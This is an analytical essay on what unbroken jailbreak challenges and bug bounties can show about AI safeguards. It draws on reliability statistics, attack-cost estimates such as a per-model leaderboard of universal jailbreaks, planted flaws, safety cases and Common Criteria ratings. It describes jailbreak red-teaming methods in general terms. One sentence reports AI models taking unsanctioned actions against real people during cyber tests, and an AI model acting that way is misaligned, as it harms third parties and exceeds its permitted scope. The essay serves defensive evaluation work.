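People who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what one can conclude from a long test in which nothing failed. They assumed that the software fails at a constant but unknown rate, that nobody changes it, and that the test resembles later use. They also assumed an observer who starts with no opinion and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

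t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so surviving a period supports only about even odds of surviving another of the same length. The chance rises to 95% only for a further period one nineteenth as long.

For Anthropic's invited programme, with effort in place of time, the formula gives a 56% chance that 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would be followed by another 3,700 without one. On these assumptions, the open round had a 44% chance of producing a break even if the system had stayed the same. SIKE's underlying idea had survived for eleven years by July 2022. The formula gives an 8% chance of a break in the twelfth year, far more than cryptographers would normally accept.

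Littlewood and Strigini agree that an observer with no prior opinion is unrealistic, so they worked out what prior belief would be needed to reach a stronger conclusion. Suppose the software has run for 1,000 hours and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, which raised it by four points. Nearly all of the confidence came from other sources, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the software.

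*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) describes a theory of certification that puts this other evidence first. Assessors start with their confidence that the software has no faults, based on the standards its developers followed, and use it to conservatively predict how the software will perform. The model with c, d and r likewise starts with a definite chance that no flaw exists. In both, a long clean record can support a strong conclusion only if there was already good reason to think the system might be flawless. That reason has to come from something other than the attacks, such as a mathematical proof or a thorough code review.

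### Attackers who learn

An adaptive attacker violates several of these assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. An ordinary user can ignore such a fault, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will, so its rate in normal use doesn't indicate how dangerous it is.

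Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to apply reliability engineering methods to security. They proposed measuring attackers' effort instead of elapsed time, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Effort would include skill, work done elsewhere (for example, on a copy of the system) and money, so a bribe would count even though it takes no time.

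This fixes the unit, but the constant rate is still a problem. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tries passwords at random and never repeats one. If there are 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and after 900 failures the next guess has one chance in 100. The owner should be more confident after 900 failures according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula, yet the next guess is ten times as likely to succeed as the first was. The attacker could also sell the list of failed passwords to someone else, who would start with only 100 left to try.

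In reliability engineering, one can in principle list every input the software might receive, but an attacker's job is often to invent something nobody has listed. In the model, the set of possible attacks grows over time, so coverage falls even if the organiser never changes the rules. AI cryptanalysis had this effect on HAWK in 2026.

The constant rate sometimes holds. Jonsson and Olovsson, in *Security intrusion process*, divided attackers' work into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed while they are learning. They succeed much more often once they begin applying standard attacks, and in this phase the times between breaches fitted a constant rate. Success becomes rarer again when they have used up the standard attacks and have to invent new ones.

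Participants in a short challenge may therefore spend most of their time learning and trying standard attacks. An unbroken result is then reasonable evidence that standard attacks don't work, and the rule of three is a fair way to express this. It is much weaker evidence about inventive attacks, which many participants may never have got as far as trying. After the first success, the rate of breaks can jump, because some flaws let attackers repeat a break with little further effort.

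### What a break costs

If attackers differ so much in skill and patience, money may be a better unit than hours. Schechter's argument about standing rewards gives a lower bound on the cost to break a system, and he also explained how to get an upper bound. If a firm buys a working attack, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break the system is no higher than that. A firm can even buy attacks on a competitor's product without the competitor's permission. A firm that doesn't know what reward to offer can start low and raise it until someone offers an attack.

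The upper bound applies better to ordinary software than to AI safeguards. A person who sells Anthropic a jailbreak for $20,000 might refuse to sell it at any price to someone making a chemical weapon.

Schechter suggested comparing the cost of breaking a system with what the attacker stands to gain. A system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100, as long as the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak fails this condition almost by definition, because whoever finds one can use it for many requests or pass it on, so the cost per use could become very small.

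In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to estimate the price of universal jailbreaks directly. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 known techniques, which can combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. If a combination passed two rounds of screening on a few harmful requests, they ran it on 72 requests in a subject. They counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

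| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is large, and the order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their cost estimates. An unbroken result is most useful in a case like this, where every model faced the same attacks and those attacks easily broke other models. A test that breaks two current models from large developers clearly has some power to detect weak safeguards.

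The estimated minimum of $14,200 depends on how much FAR.AI searched as well as on how strong the safeguards are. For a model that somebody has broken, the estimate multiplies the price of a query by the number of queries needed to test an attack, and then by the number of attacks an attacker would expect to try before finding one that works. If no attack works, the last number is infinite, so Timm and colleagues calculated as if about three had worked, which is the rule of three again. If they had tested twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the estimated minimum would have roughly doubled with no change in the models. In biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 either, that model received the same minimum as Claude Fable 5.

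The price also applies only to an attacker who picks from this fixed set of techniques at random and already has FAR.AI's tools. It covers queries but not wages. The results for Grok 4.5 show how much the attacker matters, since 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert chose.

More importantly, the researchers left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses because these were too expensive to run at that scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either, but the UK AI Security Institute had broken an earlier configuration of that model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, which would cost $750 at Schneier's figure of $125 an hour.

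The grading may also have hidden some successes. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 responses labelled by people, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If they missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. In biology they missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. The misses were probably not spread so evenly, and graders this strict still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the weaker models. Even so, the missed jailbreaks make a count of zero less convincing.

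FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says the price is "not a certificate of safety". The results support the narrower conclusion that an attacker who recombines well-known techniques without adapting them will probably have to spend a lot to break these two models and very little to break the other two.

### Whether anyone can know the coverage

The obvious objection to the model is that nobody can know c. To say that a challenge covered 60% of the possible flaws, you would need a list of all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Discovery and reporting are almost as hard to measure. A calculation built on three invented numbers could make the evidence from an unbroken result look more precise than it is.

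But a range is often enough to draw a conclusion. If we can say only that coverage was between 0.3 and 0.8, discovery between 0.2 and 0.9, and reporting between 0.7 and 1, then an unbroken result lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to between 22% and 49%. Even 22% is too high to conclude that the system is almost certainly secure, and at 49% the challenge has barely changed the starting estimate.

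The calculation also works in reverse. To lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 50% to 5%, an organiser needs cdr to be about 0.95. If the three chances are equal, each must be about 98%. The organiser would have to believe that the rules left out almost nothing and that participants would almost certainly have found and reported any flaw. Few organisers would defend all of that in public. Someone who refuses to estimate coverage but still calls the system secure is implicitly assuming that coverage was high.

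An organiser can also measure part of the answer by planting flaws. Before the challenge, an independent team puts known weaknesses into a test copy of the system and keeps the list secret. In an AI challenge, it could leave a few known jailbreaks unblocked. Afterwards, the organiser checks how many planted flaws participants reported. If they reported six out of ten, cdr is about 0.6 for flaws of that type, and an otherwise unbroken result would lower the chance of a real flaw from 50% to about 29%.

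Ten planted flaws is a small sample. If participants report six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true reporting rate runs from 26% to 88%, which puts the chance of a remaining flaw between 11% and 42%. Even if they reported all ten, the true rate could be as low as 74%, and the chance of a remaining flaw as high as 21%. With 60 reported out of 100, that chance narrows to between 23% and 33%. Planting 100 flaws in a voting system is a lot of work, but it may be feasible for a safeguard classifier.

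The team has to draw the planted flaws from the whole threat model, including the areas the rules exclude, where participants will presumably miss them. If it plants flaws only where the rules allow attacks, the result measures how well participants find and report flaws there, but coverage of the threat model remains as uncertain as before.

Flaws that come to light later can serve the same purpose. The three serious flaws in Swiss Post's system were all present while thousands of people had access to the test, but the test produced no reports of them. Zero out of three is compatible with a cdr of up to 63%, so this is weak evidence by itself. An organiser that ran challenges for years and recorded every flaw it later learned of, and whether the rules would have counted it, could eventually estimate coverage instead of guessing.

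People can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, and participants know how to look for those kinds too. NIST could have slipped a dozen weakened designs into its competition, and cryptographers might have caught every one. But nobody could have planted the weakness that broke SIKE, because nobody yet knew it was a weakness. Participants therefore probably find planted flaws at a higher rate than flaws of an unknown kind, and no experiment of this sort can measure the difference, however large its sample.

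## What a safety case may claim from a survived challenge

No experiment can measure how well a challenge covers unknown attacks, so anyone who relies on an unbroken result needs a safety case to argue for what the result doesn't establish. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

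### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, for example that a model will not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Its writers break this into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. At every level, they must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. An unbroken result is evidence for a claim at the lowest level.

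A defeater is a reason why a claim, or the support for it, may fail. In an example from Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, a safety case claims that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards resist jailbreaks because a challenge ended unbroken:

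- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, a government tester may already have a working jailbreak.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The automated grader may have missed successful attacks, as FAR.AI's graders did with nearly a quarter of real jailbreaks.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks the link between it and the claim. Participants may have attacked an older model, for instance.

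Most scope exclusions are undercutting defeaters, which means they give a reason to doubt that the result supports the safety claim, even if the result is correct. Checking the entries again won't remove that doubt, because it only shows whether the organiser recorded the result correctly. The safety case needs separate evidence about the attacks that the rules left out.

### A ladder of claims

People use the same unbroken result to support claims of very different strength. Each claim in this table requires all the premises of the claims above it, plus one more.

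| Claim | Added premise | Evidence it needs | Exclusion that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No submission met the win condition | The organiser judged every entry correctly | Entries, grading errors, appeals | One that the organiser applied afterwards but had not put in the rules |
| 2. This pool, with this effort, found no in-scope break | Anyone who found a break reported it | Active participants, hours, partial results | A refusal to accept breaks without full disclosure, which leads some finders to keep quiet |
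| 3. An in-scope break costs a stated adversary at least a given amount | Participants were as capable and well equipped as that adversary | Time to each break, time spent failing, skills, prices | A ban on tools that make a break cheaper, such as automation |
| 4. Safeguards keep misuse below a stated level | Adversaries have no cheaper route outside the scope, and the threat model is right about how many there are and how long they persist | Threat model, separate tests of excluded attacks, monitoring | Any excluded attack that gives real help, such as a set of narrow jailbreaks |
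| 5. The system is safe to deploy | Every other risk is acceptable too | Design records, tests for other harms, plans for repair | A whole type of harm outside the challenge, such as theft of the model |

Even the claim that nobody met the win condition can mislead. Anthropic, for example, set aside one apparent universal jailbreak from its invited programme because it relied on a deployment bug. The claim that nobody found a break is also less certain, because people can keep their findings secret, as VUPEN did with its Chrome sandbox escape.

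A claim about cost is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a system, but easy to overstate. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours of attacks without a successful break imply an average of at least 1,000 hours per break, or $125,000 at Schneier's rate. Because this is an average, some attackers could succeed for much less. If breaks come at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours, one attacker in ten will succeed within about 105 hours, for around $13,000. A developer should therefore state what share of attackers would succeed on a given budget.

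FAR.AI's claim is about what jailbreaks cost someone using its own toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* discloses that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, so an attacker who knows those attacks might pay less.

Concluding that a model is "safe to deploy" is the largest step. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that rest on the developer having found nothing wrong with the model. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. They want AI safety cases to draw on evidence from the system's whole life, including how the developer chose its training methods. A challenge held just before release cannot provide that range of evidence.

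### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the claim about misuse for a hypothetical developer. Their threat model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would have to work for more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm. The developer estimates the risk like this:

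1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each hour of work.
3. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate red team measures. It then extends the results into an estimate, E(r), of the time it takes to get r answers past the safeguards.
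4. Experts estimate how many people try to cause this harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time.

The model treats safeguards purely as a delay. Let Q be the number of requests a person can make use of per day. With an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the person reaches the same chance of success only after a further E(r) days:

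p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The safeguards reduce harm because more people give up before they succeed. The expected yearly harm is the number of attempts, times the damage from a successful attempt, times the average chance of success given how long people persist. The developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant and compares the remainder with a limit it set in advance.

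Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year attempt an attack that requires 100 answers from an assistant, and each can use five answers a day. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 20 days, and half of the people persist that long. The red team finds that safeguards add 40 days. Only 10% of the people persist for the full 60 days. If one in ten of those who finish succeeds, safeguards cut successful attacks from 1 a year to 0.2. If there would have been 0.1 a year without any assistant, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.1 a year.

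Now suppose the rules forbade a method that real attackers use, and that against it the safeguards add only 10 days. Attackers then need 30 days, and 35% of them persist that long. Successful attacks rise to 0.7 a year. The assistant adds 0.6 of these, six times the developer's estimate. The developer would have appeared to meet a limit of 0.2 when the true figure was three times that. The red team's data would not reveal the error, because every recorded hour was real.

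Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that the red team can do anything the novices can. Its members must be more competent than novices on average, with at least the same resources and information. They can try any input, take the requests in any order, and even buy jailbreaks on black markets. They earn large rewards for success and hold no shares in the developer. Where the law stops them from copying a real attacker, experts estimate the effect.

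Several challenges would not meet these conditions, including the Claude Fable 5 bounty, which restricted automated attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, which required a single prompt. A developer that put results from these bounties directly into the model would probably overestimate the delay.

An unbroken result also gives this method little data. If no member of the red team gets any answers, the developer learns only that E(r) is longer than the time its members spent, and any estimate beyond that is extrapolation. A challenge with some successes, such as Anthropic's open demonstration, provides better data for a safety case than one with none.

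The example also includes a plan for failure. In one simulation, someone releases a universal jailbreak after deployment, and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it would act before that happens. But the three-month estimate depends on illustrative numbers, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also accept that a month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm in a few days.

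Their outline rests on eleven lowest-level claims. If all eleven must hold, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 57%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in part of a safety case about cyber misuse. To be 95% confident in its main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. These calculations are too pessimistic if the doubts overlap, or if several different arguments support the same claim. Even so, a single unbroken challenge could hardly justify 99% confidence in anything beyond its own record.

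### The UK guidance

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommended that developers take five steps: state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or check the evidence, and sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

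A public challenge contributes to the third of these steps. The first step matters just as much for interpreting the result, because a developer that writes down its requirement beforehand cannot easily choose a more flattering one later. Anthropic introduced its category of "minor" jailbreaks only after Amazon had reported one, and a requirement written in advance might have avoided part of that dispute.

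The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre later suggested good practice for bounty and disclosure programmes that handle safeguard bypasses, as Professional Security reported. In August 2026 the institute changed its test protocols after AI models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). That change affects how the institute runs its tests and leaves the five steps unchanged. The institute's list of red-team publications up to 23 November 2026 includes no revised edition.

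The same list does include research that developers should consider when following the guidance. In February 2026 the institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In November it published a case study of how the choice of attack policy can make tests of a monitor misleading. A developer can therefore complete all five steps and still reach a false conclusion if its red team used the wrong attacks.

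### What AI could borrow from Common Criteria

Computer Weekly reported that the time the UK institute needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. This is an improvement, but time is only one of the five factors considered under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Its evaluators use the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) to rate an attack's "attack potential", meaning how capable someone would have to be to carry it out.

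| Factor | What evaluators ask | What an AI report could state |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the attack take? | Hours to the first break, and hours spent by those who failed |
| Expertise | Could a layman do it, or does it take several experts? | Participants' experience with jailbreaks and with the subject |
| Knowledge | Is public information enough? | Whether participants knew the safeguards' design or saw their verdicts |
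| Access | How hard is it to get enough access to the product? | Number of accounts and queries, and whether bans applied |
| Equipment | What tools does the attacker need? | Computing budget, automated attackers and other models |

Evaluators score each factor and add up the points. According to a summary by GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure devices, the score for time ranges from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise scores range from 0 to 8 and knowledge scores from 0 to 11.

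The total score can hide important differences between attacks. If access and equipment add no points, an amateur who uses only public information and needs more than six months scores 19. A team of experts who have critical inside information and need less than a week scores 20 (1 for time, 8 for expertise and 11 for information). A developer worried about lone amateurs should care much more about the first attack, so an AI report should publish the rating for each factor.

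A rating for attackers' knowledge would help readers interpret the UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, because the institute's experts had inside information about the monitor. Without one, a reader might conclude that any skilled outsider could do the same.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it, because repeating it may be easy once someone has published a script. It then adds the two scores, since a complete attack includes both. The distinction also suits jailbreaks, but for a universal jailbreak it would be better to keep the scores separate, because the first person may need 50 hours to find it while anyone who gets a copy may need only minutes. GlobalPlatform similarly warns about connected devices, calling the scaling of attacks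 "catastrophic".

Common Criteria also defines five levels of attack potential, from Basic to Beyond High. According to FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, evaluators who certify a product against attackers at one level must also report any remaining flaws that an attacker at the next level up could exploit. Under a similar rule, a developer that reports no universal jailbreak would have to list the broadest non-universal ones it knows about.

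iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) summarises a related European standard for evaluations of fixed length. The standard defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work each task requires, so different products should get comparable scrutiny. In an open AI challenge, people choose which model to attack, so a model may survive because it interested them less.

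Borrowing these ratings would still leave gaps. Evaluators rate only the attacks they know about. GlobalPlatform also notes that evaluations do not really consider attacks in several parts, a serious omission for AI because attackers can combine several models.

### One sentence, fully scoped

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it announced that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Using only details that Anthropic published, a fully scoped version would be:

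Before 9 June 2026, participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty spent an estimated 1,000 hours, or about 100,000 attempts, attacking the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards were similar but not identical to those of Claude Fable 5. No participant showed Anthropic a single method that unblocked most or all cyber tasks, but participants found two methods that each worked on a specific task. Unlike real attackers, they could not automate attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. In a separate private bounty on Fable 5 itself, participants made 2,000 submissions and found no jailbreak. These results do not cover later versions of the safeguards.

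This is too long for a headline, but a shorter version can keep the most important limits: "In about 1,000 hours of testing Opus 4.8 under safeguards similar to Fable 5's, bounty participants found two narrow cyber jailbreaks and no universal one." Even the long version omits the number of participants, their skills and the exact dates of the bounty, so a reader can't tell, for example, whether the 1,000 hours came from ten experts or a thousand beginners.

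### When a claim expires, and what to report

The restriction to one version matters because safeguards change quickly. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* notes that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with an updated safety classifier. The June result therefore applied to a configuration that customers had used for only a few days. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block new jailbreaks, so strictly speaking, every result would expire within a day.

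Evidence from a survived challenge can still apply after some changes to the system. If a developer adds a filter and leaves everything else alone, a request that the old system blocked should stay blocked, so most of the old evidence still applies. But if the developer retrains a classifier or makes it refuse fewer requests, attacks that used to fail may start to work. Anthropic made its classifier refuse fewer requests after its invited programme. Either change needs a new challenge, or at least a rerun of the best earlier attacks.

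A claim can also expire when the system stays the same. For example, Boundary Point Jailbreaking gave attackers a new method in February 2026, so older unbroken results became weaker evidence that a classifier could resist attack. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording which version of the system each defeater concerns and which events should prompt a review. Challenge organisers could do the same for their results.

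A report on any public attack challenge should state:

- the exact version, product and dates, and how the target differed from what customers use
- which attacks the rules banned, ignored or did not pay for, and which weaknesses the organiser already knew about
- the win condition, and how often the grader makes mistakes
- how many people actively took part, how the organiser chose them, and what skills and inside information they had
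- the hours and attempts they spent, with computing costs for AI attackers listed separately
- every partial break, with the time needed to find it and to repeat it
- the submissions that the organiser rejected, and why
- the changes to the system, new attack methods or date that will end the claim

Almost none of this would help an attacker. In areas such as biological weapons, the organiser can report how many questions a partial break got the model to answer and leave out the method.

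### What developers claim in 2026

Most claims in developers' 2026 system cards are near the bottom of the ladder. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.1, but this covers only what Anthropic knows and only jailbreaks that meet a high threshold. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI relies on several layers of protection to make misuse difficult. This amounts to a claim about how much effort misuse takes, but OpenAI doesn't give a minimum for a stated adversary.

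Both companies back these statements with much more than challenge results, including automated tests and reports from outside testers. They also released the models, so they must have judged them safe enough to deploy. But outsiders mostly lack a published argument that connects the evidence to that judgement. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an assessment of developers' earlier reports on biological risks, similarly credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but "not a full valid safety case".

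Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer argues either that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm or that safeguards control a model that has it. An unbroken result is relevant only to the second kind.

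The lack of published safety cases also affects developers' customers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. A safety case for the AI model would help the company argue that its robots are safe, but frontier developers do not currently make these available. The paper also warns that a safety case can come to no longer reflect anyone's understanding, especially if AI helped to write it and people had little time to review it.

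### Whether such careful wording is any use

A manager deciding whether to release a model might object that fully scoped claims are too weak to act on. The decision is yes or no, and a paragraph about 1,000 hours of testing on an older model does not settle it. Every test has limits, and developers who waited for proof that no attack exists would never release anything.

A claim limited to the conditions of the challenge cannot justify deployment by itself. But stronger wording would add no evidence, and it would hide how much the decision depends on other safeguards, mainly code review, monitoring and rapid repair. A manager who knows what the challenge left out can at least ask whether one of these covers it.

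There is good evidence that reviewers with deeper access can find flaws that a public challenge misses. People reading Swiss Post's source code and documents found three serious flaws that the intrusion test had missed. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent when OpenAI gave it deep, non-public access. The firm also reports that OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT agent within one business day after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported them. If an attack takes months to carry out, a repair that fast could matter more than whether a challenge ended unbroken.

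Repair also has limits, because a developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer learns of jailbreaks when its classifiers flag them, when someone posts them online, or when someone reports them for a reward. If a jailbreak gets past the classifiers and its finder keeps it secret, the developer may never repair it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Repair also does little to stop an attacker who needs only one answer, or who has downloaded the model's weights and can keep running the unrepaired version.

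How much a developer can rely on repair therefore depends on the threat. If an attack takes months and leaves traces that a monitor would notice, a modest claim from a challenge may be enough, provided the developer has shown that it can detect and fix problems in time. If one undetected success could cause a catastrophe, monitoring and repair may come too late. The developer then needs strong evidence that the attack would fail the first time, and an unbroken challenge can provide only a small part of that evidence.
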